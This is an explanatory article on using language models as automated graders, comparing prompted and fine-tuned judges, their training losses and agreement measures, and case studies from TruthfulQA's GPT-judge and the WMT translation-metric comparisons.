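# Fine-tuned and prompted language models as automated evaluators

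## How a language model is made into an evaluator

An automated evaluator, or judge, is a language model that grades text written by another model, called the generator. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures give low marks to good answers that are worded differently from a reference text. These measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words an answer shares with the reference. A prompted judge is a general model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, that follows written grading instructions. A tuned judge is a model that developers have trained further on examples that already have a grade, called a label.

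*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of prompting a strong model as a judge. The researchers wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time on first-turn answers, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

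In the same paper, the researchers made an early tuned judge by training Vicuna-13B, an open model, on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. Before this training, Vicuna failed to produce a readable verdict in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt. Afterwards, it agreed with voters on 85.5% of comparisons without ties, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties included, it agreed on 56.8%, well short of GPT-4.

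### Two judges for one task

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether each of its support chatbot's replies is acceptable. A customer asks whether they can return opened headphones after three weeks, and the chatbot politely says yes. The shop accepts returns of opened goods only within fourteen days, so a human grader who knows the policy would fail the reply.

For a prompted judge, the developer writes something like this:

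> You are grading replies from a shop's support chatbot. A reply is acceptable if it answers the customer's question, agrees with the policy below and promises nothing that the policy rules out. Give one sentence of reasoning. Then write ACCEPTABLE or UNACCEPTABLE on a line of its own.

Software adds the policy, the customer's message and the chatbot's reply to the prompt, then reads the verdict from the last line of the model's output. The developer can also include a few graded examples in the prompt. The model's weights stay fixed, and the developer changes the grading standard by editing the prompt.

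Instructions do not always have the intended effect. Zheng and colleagues instructed the judge to disregard the order of the two answers. Yet when they swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65.0% of cases. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised that to 77.5% but barely changed GPT-4's agreement with people. The problem persists in newer models. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

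The order of outputs matters only in pairwise comparison, where the judge picks the better of two. The shop's judge uses pointwise scoring, grading one reply at a time. Comparing pairs can reveal small differences that separate scores miss, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten outputs to 4,950 for a hundred. A common remedy for order effects is to run each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, which doubles the number of judgments. The shop also needs to know whether a reply meets a minimum standard, and the better of two replies may still be unacceptable.

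*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps in building a tuned judge: collecting data, designing a prompt and training. The shop would draw replies from its logs, preferably from several versions of the chatbot, and ask people to grade them. Having two or three people grade each reply would show how often they disagree. A strong model can grade the replies more cheaply, but the judge then learns that model's standard, which may differ from the shop's.

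In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) worked with replies from e-commerce chatbots. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization, and the rounded average served as the label. The researchers trained on 9,615 replies and held out 1,941, which they used only for testing.

Most projects also need a third portion, the validation set, for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Zheng and colleagues used 2,000 votes for this and tested on 3,000 others. Replies from one conversation belong in the same portion; otherwise the test set contains near-copies of the training data. Choosing settings on the test set makes the result look better than it is. Janusko and colleagues did this to a small degree by reporting, for each model, whichever of two starting points scored better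 on the held-out replies. Most of the gains remained in repeat runs with different random seeds.

### What training minimises

During training, the model reads the prompt and the reply and produces a verdict. A formula called the loss measures how far the verdict is from the label, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. Vicuna and the e-commerce judges went through their training examples three times. Three losses are in common use.

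Cross-entropy suits a verdict. If x is the input and y is the correct label, the loss is

L = −log p(y | x),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A judge that gives "unacceptable" a probability of 0.9 for the headphones reply incurs a loss of 0.11. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30. When the label takes several tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the loss adds up over them. Janusko and colleagues counted only the tokens of the score and the end marker, so that training did not also push the model to reproduce the customer's message.

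Squared error suits a score. The developer typically replaces the model's word output with a single number s and minimises

L = (s − g)²,

where g is the human grade. If people gave a reply 5, a score of 4 costs 1 and a score of 1 costs 16. Cross-entropy over the digits has no such built-in distance, because 4 and 1 are simply two wrong tokens.

The Bradley–Terry loss suits pairs. It goes back to a 1952 model of comparisons in which each item has a hidden strength. The judge gives each reply a score r, and the probability that people prefer reply a to reply b is

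P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A reward model is a judge whose scores are used to train another model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually train reward models by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the score given to a reply, σ is the logistic function, and the winner is the reply that people preferred. If the winner scores two points higher, the implied probability that people prefer it is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, compared with a loss of 2.13 if the loser scores two points higher.

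The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change the result. A judge trained only on pairs can therefore rank the shop's replies, but its scores do not show which replies are acceptable. The shop would need separately graded replies to set that cutoff. The basic form of the formula also does not allow for pairs that people consider equal.

Where both scores and pairwise preferences are available, scores may be the better training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares the two on datasets with the same underlying answers, and the models trained on scores did much better. Earlier work with models of around 70 billion parameters had found little difference. The two training aims are related, since *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the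 squared error of the scores also lowers an upper bound on the rate of wrongly ordered pairs.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, reduces this by freezing the original weights and training, for each large matrix, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, the method cut trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and GPU memory by a factor of three. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on 2025 experiments at Thinking Machines Lab, reports that LoRA can match full training if the settings are right.

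Janusko and colleagues trained even fewer parameters. They froze the entire model and learned only 32 vectors that go in front of the text. This method, called soft prompt tuning, is a borderline case of fine-tuning because the model's own weights never change, but like other tuning it needs labels, a loss and a held-out test.

### Measuring agreement with people

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. It can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose people accept 90% of 1,000 replies, and a judge accepts 90% at random. The two verdicts are both "accept" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the replies and both "reject" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%, even though the judge accepts 90 of the 100 replies that people rejected.

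Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the judge and people actually agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each side uses each verdict. For the random judge both are 0.82, so kappa is zero. A judge that accepts every reply has a higher accuracy, 90%, but its kappa is also zero. A third judge that accepts 870 of the 900 good replies and 30 of the 100 bad ones agrees with people 94% of the time and has a kappa of 0.12 / 0.18 = 0.67.

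Correcting for chance agreement can reveal a difference between judges with similar raw agreement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of overall preferences and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) explains that kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common each label is. A judge that correctly classifies 90% of good replies and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the replies are bad, but about 0.14 if one in a hundred is bad. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and bad replies, is 0.90 in both settings, and 0.50 for the judge that accepts everything. For the shop, the two rates themselves are probably the most useful figures to report.

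Gaps between accuracy and kappa are also harder to interpret when there are ties. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 prompted judges. On the MT-Bench votes of Zheng and colleagues, their best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, an accuracy of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which their accuracy figure excludes and their kappa appears to include.

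For scores on a scale, researchers often use rank correlation, which measures how closely the judge's ordering of the outputs matches people's. Spearman's version converts both sets of scores to ranks and correlates the ranks. Kendall's version takes the share of output pairs that the judge and people put in the same order and subtracts the share they put in opposite orders. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge orders as people do. Without ties, a pairwise accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.5.

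These order-based measures are unaffected when a judge scores everything twenty points too high, so a report on scores should also include the average error. Krippendorff's alpha, which Janusko and colleagues used, is related to kappa and can handle ordered scales. It is 1 for perfect agreement, around 0 for chance agreement, and negative when the judge and people disagree systematically.

Prompted judges need a held-out test too, because a developer can overfit a prompt to a set of labels by repeatedly rewording it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) refined a prompt on 540 graded examples and then tested it on 108 others. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, fell from 0.555 to 0.350 with DeepSeek as the judge but barely changed with Kimi, from 0.712 to 0.711.

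### Why training on labels might help

In the e-commerce study, the trained version of Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, agreed with human raters more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on bias, toxicity and personalization. However, the GPT models received only a short rubric, not the longer guideline written for the human raters. A result like this can have several causes, and four should be considered separately because some can be fixed with fewer resources than training requires.

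One hypothesis is that the standard is easier to show than to state. The shop's staff may recognise an evasive reply at once and still struggle to write a rule for it. Janusko and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving their untrained models the full guideline. On toxicity, agreement rose for all four models, and alpha for Qwen 3.5 9B went from −0.398 to 0.757. On bias and personalization, the effect was mixed. Training still produced higher agreement than the guideline did, so better instructions closed much of the gap on toxicity but not all of it. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), however, clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with one another but not with people.

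A tuned judge might also outperform an untuned one because the untuned judge recognizes the right qualities but weighs them differently from the graders. For example, both may find one reply warmer and the other more complete, yet prefer different replies. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 judges to compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, and to name an overall winner. Excluding two judges with severe position bias, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. *JudgeProfile* then kept each judge's attribute verdicts but fitted new weights to reference labels, some from people and some from models or benchmarks. This raised average accuracy on held-out data from 66.48% to 71.97% without changing any model.

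Rubrics often list criteria without saying how to weigh them when they conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines such rubrics, which leave the result to the judge's own trade-offs. But different weights cannot fully explain why judges disagree. When judges in the *JudgeProfile* study disagreed on the winner, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. Weighting explains disagreements about tone and detail better than those about correctness.

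A simpler possibility is miscalibration, where the judge uses the scale differently from people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small local models with nine human raters on a scale of 0 to 100. On average, LLaMA-3-8B scored 23 points too high and Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 points too high. Subtracting a constant corrects this kind of error, and estimating the constant takes some labels but no training. It would not have made these judges reliable, because their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340, while pairs of human raters correlated at 0.967 on average. In the e-commerce study, Llama 3.1 8B partly reversed the toxicity scale, and flipping its scores raised alpha from −0.539 to 0.391. Developers should try corrections like these before concluding that training did more than fix how a judge uses the scale.

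The task may instead need knowledge that the model lacks. A judge that has never seen the fourteen-day rule cannot fail the headphones reply for the right reason. A model could learn the rule indirectly from labels, but putting the policy in the prompt is more direct. Zheng and colleagues found that adding information to the prompt also helped with grading mathematics. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 had written those reference solutions itself, before seeing the answers it was to grade, so in many of these trials it already had the knowledge it needed but was misled by the wrong answers.

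General models have also narrowed the knowledge gap without being tuned as evaluators. On JudgeBench, a test whose labels record objective correctness, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.309 for GPT-4o and 0.606 for the newer GPT-5.4. On the human preferences of MT-Bench, the values were 0.451 and 0.457. Disagreement among the human voters limits how high the MT-Bench values can go. Even so, the contrast suggests that unstated standards and different weightings will remain reasons to tune for longer than missing knowledge will.

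### What training may cost

Training a model for one grading task can weaken its other abilities. Huang and colleagues tested four open judges with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The judges did well on test sets built like their training data but much worse in a grading format they had not trained on, such as when a judge trained to score single answers had to choose between two.

Instructions also had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues asked two of the judges to grade a specific aspect, such as factuality, the results were roughly the same as with the original general prompt. Adding examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped and sometimes hurt. They argue that training had turned the models into classifiers for a single task. For the shop, adding a line about refund promises to the prompt might therefore change nothing.

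Fine-tuning does not always cause this loss. Feng and colleagues found that most specialised judges gave more consistent verdicts after tuning. Janusko and colleagues trained four small models to judge toxicity in shop replies, then tested them on 940 isolated statements from ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset. Training improved agreement for all four models. The best reached an alpha of 0.619, while three of the four had scored below zero before training. The untrained models worked from a short rubric, which made them a weak baseline.

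Judges also need upkeep. If the shop extends its return window to thirty days, the owner of a prompted judge edits a sentence and checks the result. The owner of a tuned judge may need new labels, another training run and a new test, and old labels that reflect the fourteen-day rule would now train the judge to give wrong answers. Replacing the underlying model can mean starting again. Janusko and colleagues trained separate vectors for every combination of model and grading dimension, and they advise against assuming that vectors made for one model will work in another. Prompted judges need maintenance too, because providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. A tuned judge on the shop's own servers keeps the same weights until the shop replaces them.

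## Truthful answers: the trained judge of the TruthfulQA benchmark

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to make a language model repeat a popular misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. They graded informativeness separately. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that warned against common myths, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

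The researchers graded the answers themselves, without seeing which model had written them. For each answer they chose one of 13 descriptions, such as "mostly true" or "mixed true/false". Each description had a fixed score between 0 and 1, and an answer that scored at least 0.5 counted as true.

Because human evaluation was slow, the researchers also trained a judge, GPT-judge, from the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which OpenAI offered as Curie. The training set had about 22,400 examples, each with a question, an answer and a label of true or false. The researchers had written about 6,900 of the answers as true or false reference answers. The other 15,500 or so came from 19 combinations of model and prompt, and people had labelled them. The judge receives only the question and the answer, without any reference answers, and its score is the probability it gives to the word "yes". Any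 facts it uses to assess an answer must therefore come from its original training or from the labels.

### Holding out a model family

Lin and colleagues estimated how well GPT-judge would evaluate answers from a new model. They divided their generators into four families: GPT-3, GPT-Neo/J, GPT-2 and UnifiedQA, a model built for question answering. They trained a judge on three families plus the reference answers, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this for each family.

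The TruthfulQA paper compares the judge with three simpler metrics. Each measures how similar an answer is to the nearest true reference answer and the nearest false one, and labels the answer true if the true reference is closer. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, BLEURT is a trained measure of similar meaning, and GPT-3-Sim is a GPT-3 model tuned to recognise equivalent answers. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label on answers from the largest model in each family.

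| Held-out model | Calling every answer false | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-3-Sim | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 79.6 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| GPT-J 6B | 73.3 | 77.7 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 93.5 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 70.5 | 76.7 | 75.3 | 73.9 | 91.9 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 46.1 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 |

The judge's lead is widest on UnifiedQA, whose answers least resemble those of the GPT models. The paper's headline accuracy range of 90–96% fits these large models better than the full set of 19 combinations, where accuracy ran from 79.8% to 96.2%. The lowest figure came from a prompt that made GPT-3 answer in the style of a blog post. Kappa, calculated from the paper's figures, is roughly 0.81 to 0.88 for the four models in the table and 0.57 for the blog-style answers.

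Holding out a whole model family is a harder test of the judge than a random split. Every question has 19 model answers, and models from the same family often give nearly identical ones. For example, two sizes of GPT-3 both replied "He does not" when asked whether Ted Cruz has a secret identity. A random split could put one of these answers in the training set and the other in the test set, so the judge could succeed by memorization. Holding out the family keeps these near-copies out of the training set. It also matches how people use such a judge, which is to grade a model that did not exist when the labels were collected.

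Even so, the test was narrow. All 817 questions were in the training data every time, which suited a judge meant only for those questions but gives no evidence about how it would perform on others. The judge had also trained on the reference answers, and about 80% of the answers that people graded were close in meaning to one of them, so much of the test measured whether the judge could recognise a familiar claim in new words. The same few people labelled both the training and the test answers. All four model families came from a period when models mostly wrote short answers and were usually wrong.

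Lin and colleagues noticed that GPT-judge made errors on longer answers. It wrongly marked as false a reply that joked about the Loch Ness Monster before naming the Atlantic salmon as the lake's largest animal. It made the same error on a careful answer about swallowing powdered glass, which began by saying that the result depends on particle size. They concluded that human evaluation should remain the gold standard.

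### OpenAI withdraws the model

Lin and colleagues released the training data for GPT-judge, but OpenAI kept the weights. Other researchers made their own copies through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that Curie and the other original GPT-3 models would shut down on January 4, 2024. Customers who still wanted a fine-tuned model would have to fine-tune a newer one. An August 2023 notice in OpenAI's *Deprecations* confirmed that models tuned through the old service would also become inaccessible on January 4.

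OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for davinci-002, the suggested successor to Curie, on October 28, 2024, and scheduled the model's shutdown for September 28, 2026. Under the company's current schedule, existing customers of its self-serve fine-tuning platform will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI will keep running models they have already tuned until it retires the underlying model.

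Anyone testing a new method after January 2024 therefore could not use the judge that produced the older published scores. A fair comparison now requires the older models' answers, so that one judge can grade both sets.

### Open and prompted replacements

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to make two open substitutes, one that judges truth and one that judges informativeness. Anyone can download the weights, so the judges remain available regardless of a provider's retirement schedule. According to its model page, the truth judge, *truthfulqa-truth-judge-llama2-7B*, is intended only for the TruthfulQA questions and may fail on others.

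Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) carried out the fullest check of such replacements in *Truth Knows No Language*, for which they translated the benchmark into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. In each language, people graded 100 answers from each of four models. Three were instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, and the fourth was a base model, which has no instruction tuning. The graders had to look up any claims that the reference answers did not cover.

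In English, Ai2's judge agreed with these graders at a kappa of 0.71. The researchers' best new judge, a Gemma 2 9B model trained on the original labels and machine translations of them, reached 0.74. With 400 answers, a gap of 0.03 could easily be chance, and the researchers had picked the Gemma judge because it scored well against these same human labels. The advantage was much clearer in Basque, where kappa was 0.20 for Ai2's judge and 0.60 for the Gemma judge.

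Judges of informativeness did worse. On the instruction-tuned models, they barely agreed with people, and many flagged no uninformative answers. This may be partly because such answers were rare, which tends to lower kappa. People found 90% to 98% of these models' English answers informative. On the base model, the best informativeness judge reached a kappa of 0.78.

Other researchers turned to prompted judges and put the benchmark's reference answers in the prompt. *LoFiT* (2024) and *TruthFlow* (2025), which both present methods for making models more truthful, used GPT-4, and *Listen to the Layers* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cite the loss of the GPT-3 models as the reason. These judges still depend on a provider to keep the model available. OpenAI scheduled the GPT-4 version used in *LoFiT* for shutdown on March 26, 2026.

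No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well a prompted model matches human labels on TruthfulQA's true-or-false decision. The nearest result comes from *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), in which GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority of five doctoral students on 99 of 100 answers to questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark. That task is easier because trivia questions usually have one short correct answer, whereas a TruthfulQA judge often has to decide whether a qualified, several-sentence reply contains anything false. The result shows that a small prompted model can check facts against a known answer, but it is little evidence of how well one would judge TruthfulQA replies.

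### Scores from different judges

Judges fine-tuned on the same labels give similar scores. Calvo Figueras and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model as a second judge on the same data, and its English scores for eight generators were within about two percentage points of the Gemma judge's. The gap reached four points in Basque.

Prompted judges can differ far more. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) gave three prompted judges the same rubric and the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers to all 817 questions. The share of answers judged both truthful and informative was 61.1% with Llama-3.3-70B, 50.6% with Qwen-235B and 39.4% with GPT-6 Astra. Published scores for one model could therefore differ by more than 20 points because of the choice of judge alone.

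Comparing two methods under the same judge avoids this problem only if the judge treats both alike. Sun also tested self-critique, in which the model reviews its first answer and writes a revised one. Revision raised the score by 3.1 points under the Llama judge and 2.7 under Qwen, but lowered it by 3.9 under Astra. The disagreement came mainly from the 408 revisions that were longer than the original answer, where the score rose by 7.1 points under the Llama judge and fell by 7.4 under Astra. Shorter revisions made no clear difference under any of the judges.

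Sun suggests that a strict judge has more chances to find a false claim in a longer answer, but had no human labels to test this, so it is unknown which judge was right. In the study by Calvo Figueras and colleagues, people rated 98 of 100 English answers from the same generator as informative and 67 as truthful, which is closer to the Llama judge's figure than to Astra's. But those were different answers, generated with a different prompt, and most of the original answers in Sun's study were cut off mid-sentence by a length limit.

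### What the benchmark's authors recommend

Two of the original authors have since revised the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge. In the old version, several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could improve its chances by choosing the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the question.

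Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a new version that offers one true and one false answer of similar length and format. They strongly recommend it over the old multiple-choice versions, although models scored about the same on the old and new versions and probably had not been exploiting the flaw significantly.

This recommendation does not supply a new judge for written answers, so researchers who want to know how truthfully a model answers open questions still need people or a judge to grade the answers. Choosing the true statement from a pair is a different task from writing one, and a model's results on the two can differ. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that an older multiple-choice score matched human verdicts on written answers much less closely than their tuned judge did, but they did not test the new two-option version.

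### Grading new models with an old judge

The 2021 paper contained an early hint of how GPT-judge would handle better models. Lin and colleagues tested it on the answers of their human participant, none of which were in the training data, and reported an accuracy of 89.5%. This was close to its accuracy on held-out model families, but a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94%, because 94% of the participant's answers were true. GPT-judge made about 26 mistakes on the participant's 250 answers. Only 15 of those answers were false, so at least 11 of the mistakes must have been rejections of true answers.

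A judge can mislead about new models even if its error rates stay the same. If a share t of the answers is true, and the judge rejects a share a of the true ones and accepts a share b of the false ones, the measured score is

t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b.

Suppose the judge marks 10% of truthful answers as false (a) and 5% of false answers as truthful (b). An older model that is truthful 20% of the time would score 22%, so the judge would look well calibrated. A newer model that is truthful 90% of the time would score 81.5%, which is 8.5 points too low.

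Error rates may also change as answers become longer and more qualified. Ai2's kappa of 0.71 on newer models is lower than the 0.81 to 0.88 implied by the 2021 tests, but the judge, the graders and the generators all differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to newer answers alone. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) studies the effect of newer answers under controlled conditions.

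An old judge may also be too lenient. The Gemma judge of Calvo Figueras and colleagues rated 84.0% of Gemma 2 27B's English answers as truthful across the whole benchmark, while people rated 73 of the 100 they graded as truthful. The sampled questions may have been harder than average, but the gap is in the opposite direction from the mistakes that Lin and colleagues described. To use such a judge on a new model, a developer would need to have people grade a sample of that model's answers, and to count wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers separately.

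## Translation quality: trained metrics and prompted models in the yearly WMT comparison

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared automatic evaluators of translation with human ratings every year since 2008, a regular check that TruthfulQA lacks. Each year, translation systems translate the same unseen texts, and people rate some of the translations. Developers of evaluators submit scores for the same translations, and the organisers measure how closely those scores match the human ratings.

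Translation researchers call any automatic score a metric. Some metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, measure overlap with a human reference translation; chrF counts shared characters instead of words. COMET and MetricX are judges fine-tuned on ratings collected in earlier years. GEMBA is a prompted judge and needs no ratings for training.

### How people rate a translation

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and give it a category, such as fluency, and a severity. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which a major error adds 5 points, most minor errors add 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. Text too garbled to separate into individual errors adds 25. A system's score is its average total per segment, where a segment is a sentence or paragraph of the test, and lower scores are better.

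*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) gives the example of a system translating an Italian sentence that means "We don't speak Italian" as "I don't speak Spanish!" A rater who marked "Spanish" as a major error and "I" as a minor one would give the translation 6 points.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the error categories. The rater marks the errors and their severity, then sets a slider between 0 and 100, where 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. Marking the errors first makes the rater look closely before choosing a number. For 2026, WMT adopted a contrastive version of ESA, in which the rater sees three translations of the same text at once (WMT, 2026).

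Much of the training data for fine-tuned judges comes from an older method, direct assessment, in which raters give each translation a single score without marking errors. Freitag and colleagues note that crowdworkers' direct assessment scores are not reliable enough for evaluating high-quality translations.

### How COMET, MetricX and GEMBA work

COMET-22 starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder (a model that turns text into vectors but does not generate text). The encoder produces vectors for the source, the translation and the reference, and a small network combines them into a score. The training ratings are direct assessments from WMT 2017 to 2019 and a separate collection, MLQE-PE. A related model, CometKiwi, uses only the source and the translation, so it can score translations that have no reference.

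MetricX-25 starts from Gemma 3 12B, a much larger open model from Google. Its developers converted it to output a number and trained it in two stages on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. The first stage used direct assessments, standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The second mixed MQM scores with direct assessments converted to MQM's 0–25 range. A tag in the input indicates which type of rating to predict.

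Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced GEMBA, which prompts a GPT model to rate a translation, in 2023. In the 2024 entry, GEMBA-ESA, the model follows the human procedure of identifying errors before giving a score. The 2025 entry, GEMBA-v2, uses GPT-4.1 mini without a reference translation. That year the organisers also gave 12 general models a simple prompt based on ESA, without worked examples.

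### Ranking systems and scoring segments

A judge can be useful for choosing the better of two translation systems but poor at identifying good individual translations, or the reverse. In this invented example, people and two judges score systems A and B on four segments.

| Segment | People (A / B) | Judge 1 (A / B) | Judge 2 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 / 70 | 70 / 75 | 80 / 75 |
| 2 | 80 / 75 | 75 / 80 | 80 / 75 |
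| 3 | 85 / 80 | 95 / 70 | 80 / 75 |
| 4 | 65 / 75 | 90 / 75 | 50 / 85 |
| Average | 80 / 75 | 82.5 / 75 | 72.5 / 77.5 |

Judge 1 correctly puts system A ahead on average but picks the better translation only for segment 3. Judge 2 picks the better translation for every segment but ranks system B first because it exaggerates the difference on segment 4.

Random errors largely cancel out over many segments. If a judge's errors are independent and typically about 20 points, the error in its average score over 400 segments is about 20 / √400 = 1 point. A consistent bias for or against one system does not cancel out, however many segments the test has.

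WMT measures the two abilities separately. At system level, the organisers use soft pairwise accuracy. For every pair of systems, they run a statistical test of whether the first is better, once on the human ratings and once on the judge's scores. The result is the average over all pairs of

1 − |p_people − p_judge|,

where p is the p-value of the test. If people's ratings give 0.02 and the judge's scores give 0.03, the pair contributes 0.99. If the judge sees no difference and gives 0.50, the pair contributes 0.52.

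At segment level, the 2024 and 2025 contests measured how often each judge agreed with people on which of two translations of the same source text was better, or whether they were tied. Judges that output long decimals rarely give two translations exactly the same score, so the organisers set a threshold for each judge and treated smaller differences as ties.

### 2022 to 2024: tuned judges ahead

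In the 2022 WMT comparison, fine-tuned metrics agreed with human judgments better than metrics that measure text overlap with a reference translation. In 2023, they also worked well on translations written by large language models, and Freitag and colleagues confirmed this in 2024 for English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese.

The 2024 ranking averaged agreement over both levels and all three language pairs. An entry that combined several metrics came first with 0.725, but its lead over MetricX-24-Hybrid, which scored 0.721, was not statistically significant. GEMBA-ESA scored 0.711, COMET-22 0.688, chrF 0.608 and BLEU 0.589.

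MetricX scored higher than GEMBA-ESA partly because only MetricX received a reference translation. Without a reference, MetricX scored 0.714, and the organisers gave it the same rank as GEMBA-ESA. So when both had the same information, MetricX's training on years of expert ratings gave it almost no advantage over a prompted GPT model.

Judges could also earn credit on the test without checking meaning. The organisers included control judges that lacked information needed to assess a translation properly. One was given only the translation, without the source or the reference, and scored 0.650, above chrF and CometKiwi.

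### 2025: a split between systems and segments

The 2025 contest was much harder. It covered 16 language pairs, including English to Bhojpuri and English to Maasai, and the organisers chose long passages likely to be difficult to translate. The table shows results from Lavie and colleagues for the 14 pairs that had reference translations.

| Judge | Type | Uses reference | System level | Segment level |
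|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted (OpenAI o3) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted (GPT-4.1 mini) | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning, not trained on ratings | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Tuned | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
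| COMET-22 | Tuned | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | Tuned | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Large prompted models ranked systems best. Small ones did worse, with Mistral-7B scoring 0.527, about the same as CometKiwi. At segment level, YiSi-1 and chrF beat every tuned judge, although chrF led COMET-22 by only 0.015. MetricX-25-Ref did no better than COMET-22 there, despite its larger base model and newer training ratings.

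The low segment scores of some prompted models probably come from ties. One control judge uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of that text the same score and is correct only when human raters also tied them. Its score of 0.193 implies that the raters tied about 19% of pairs. A judge that guessed at random and never declared a tie would then score about 0.40. Claude 4 scored lower, at 0.352, which suggests that it often gave different translations the same score. Such coarse scoring has little effect on an average over many segments.

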